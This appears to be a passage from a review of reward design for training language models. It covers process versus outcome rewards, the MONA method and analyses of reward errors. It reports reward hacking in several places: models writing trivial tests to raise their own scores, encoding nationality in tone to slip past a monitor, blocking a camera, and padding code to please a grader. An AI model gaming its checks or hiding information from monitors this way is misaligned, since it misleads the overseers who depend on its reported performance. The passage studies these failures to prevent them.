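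Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a final reward on a tenth of the training problems. This version stayed stable and averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks. Almost all of its lead over the other two versions comes from one competition set, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and they scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions average between 45% and 46%.

Even a combined reward can fail. In one run with doubled process scores, the model began producing very long, repetitive answers that still ended in the right result. The answer checker accepted them, the process reward model did not penalize the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

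### The case for judging methods

Some safety researchers worry about reward hacking and so prefer feedback on methods even where final results are easy to check. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, 2022) argues that a system trained on results will use whatever method scores well, including one its developers don't understand. If people approve each step because they can see why it makes sense, the system has less incentive to find a hidden way to score well. This matters most for tasks where the true result arrives too late to train on, such as long-term planning, or where the system could influence how people measure the result.

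Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and showed that scoring the steps is not enough. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, also prevents rewards from later turns from flowing back to earlier ones. At turn $t$, the two kinds of training maximize

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\ge t} r_j\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \mathbb{E}\big[r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t\big]$$

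Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for the turn. The approval $r^A_t$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose purpose the overseer recognizes.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which it had to run against its own tests. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and the model's program then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing turn with 2.0 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 1 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by writing easier tests.

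The results matched this reasoning in ten runs of each method. Ordinary training produced trivial tests, a high measured reward and poor programs. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback on each turn. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, so the experiment shows that this mechanism exists but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in practice.

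In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application, the performance of the ordinarily trained model fell sharply, but the model trained with MONA still scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

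The monitor's penalty probably didn't teach the model to hide the information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the original model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and got both blocks into the hole. Under MONA, the agent pushed in only one block, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task, but with some settings it still performed well without the hack.

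### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognize the strategy as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think monitoring and repairing the reward is enough. They propose it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

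The MONA experiments don't measure how much useful ability a model would lose on realistic tasks under the restriction. The search experiments by Wei, Zeng and colleagues suggest the loss could matter, because training each turn separately on its own reward gave lower accuracy than training on the final reward. But their turn rewards checked simple properties of a search, while MONA's approval is supposed to reflect how much an action will help later.

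The restriction also excludes many step rewards in current use. Labels made by continuing a solution to the end depend on results, as do the scores in PRIME and iStar. Such rewards may speed up learning, but they can also reward the step that set up a hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task by basing approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model. The policy learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the use of nationality returned.

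### When the judge is wrong

The main objection to judging methods is that the judge can also be wrong. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack over several turns, but not the incentive to mislead the overseer within one turn. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their programming agent could still write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected outputs. They argue that hacks within a single step are usually easier to detect, but developers must choose steps small enough to evaluate.

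A policy can learn to exploit a judge's tendencies even if neither plans it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a language model to grade web pages from their code and screenshots, and the policy learned to raise its grades by writing longer and longer code. The team then had a program click through each page in a browser and based the grade on what happened. Code length stayed stable, and the pages improved. Training against a judge of written reasoning can similarly teach a model to write reasoning that conceals a hack it still uses.

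Zhang recommends checking judges' scores against what happens when a rollout continues. This would reveal a judge that gives high scores to useless steps. However, it conflicts with MONA if the results of the check influence the overseer's approval, because the policy could then gain from actions approved only for their results. Developers therefore have to decide which error is the greater risk for their task. An exact check on a mathematics answer leaves little to exploit, and a fallible judge of steps may make training worse. When the model can influence the measured result, an independent judgment of the method protects against hacks that the final score would reward.

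### Reward errors that do no harm

A mistake in the reward doesn't always damage training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which answers become more likely under a policy gradient. In their simplest case, where learning about one answer says nothing about the others, training changes an answer's logit (the number that the policy converts into a probability) at the rate

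$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. An error is harmless if the answer still scores below average, since training discourages it anyway. An error is also nearly harmless if the policy almost never produces the answer. This second protection wears off, because the proof covers a limited amount of training and requires the initial probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. A rare hack may therefore have no effect for a long time and then spread.

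Some reward errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.64, so both answers are above average, but the mediocre answer's logit rises about 176 times as fast. The policy can settle on the mediocre answer and take very long to move away from it. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and the policy moves toward it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability shrinks. The proof assumes one prompt and exact gradients. If the two answers resemble each other, learning the mediocre one does not necessarily delay learning the best one.

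In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. But in some other cases where one instruction was much easier, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a developer can't choose between the rewards from initial success rates alone.
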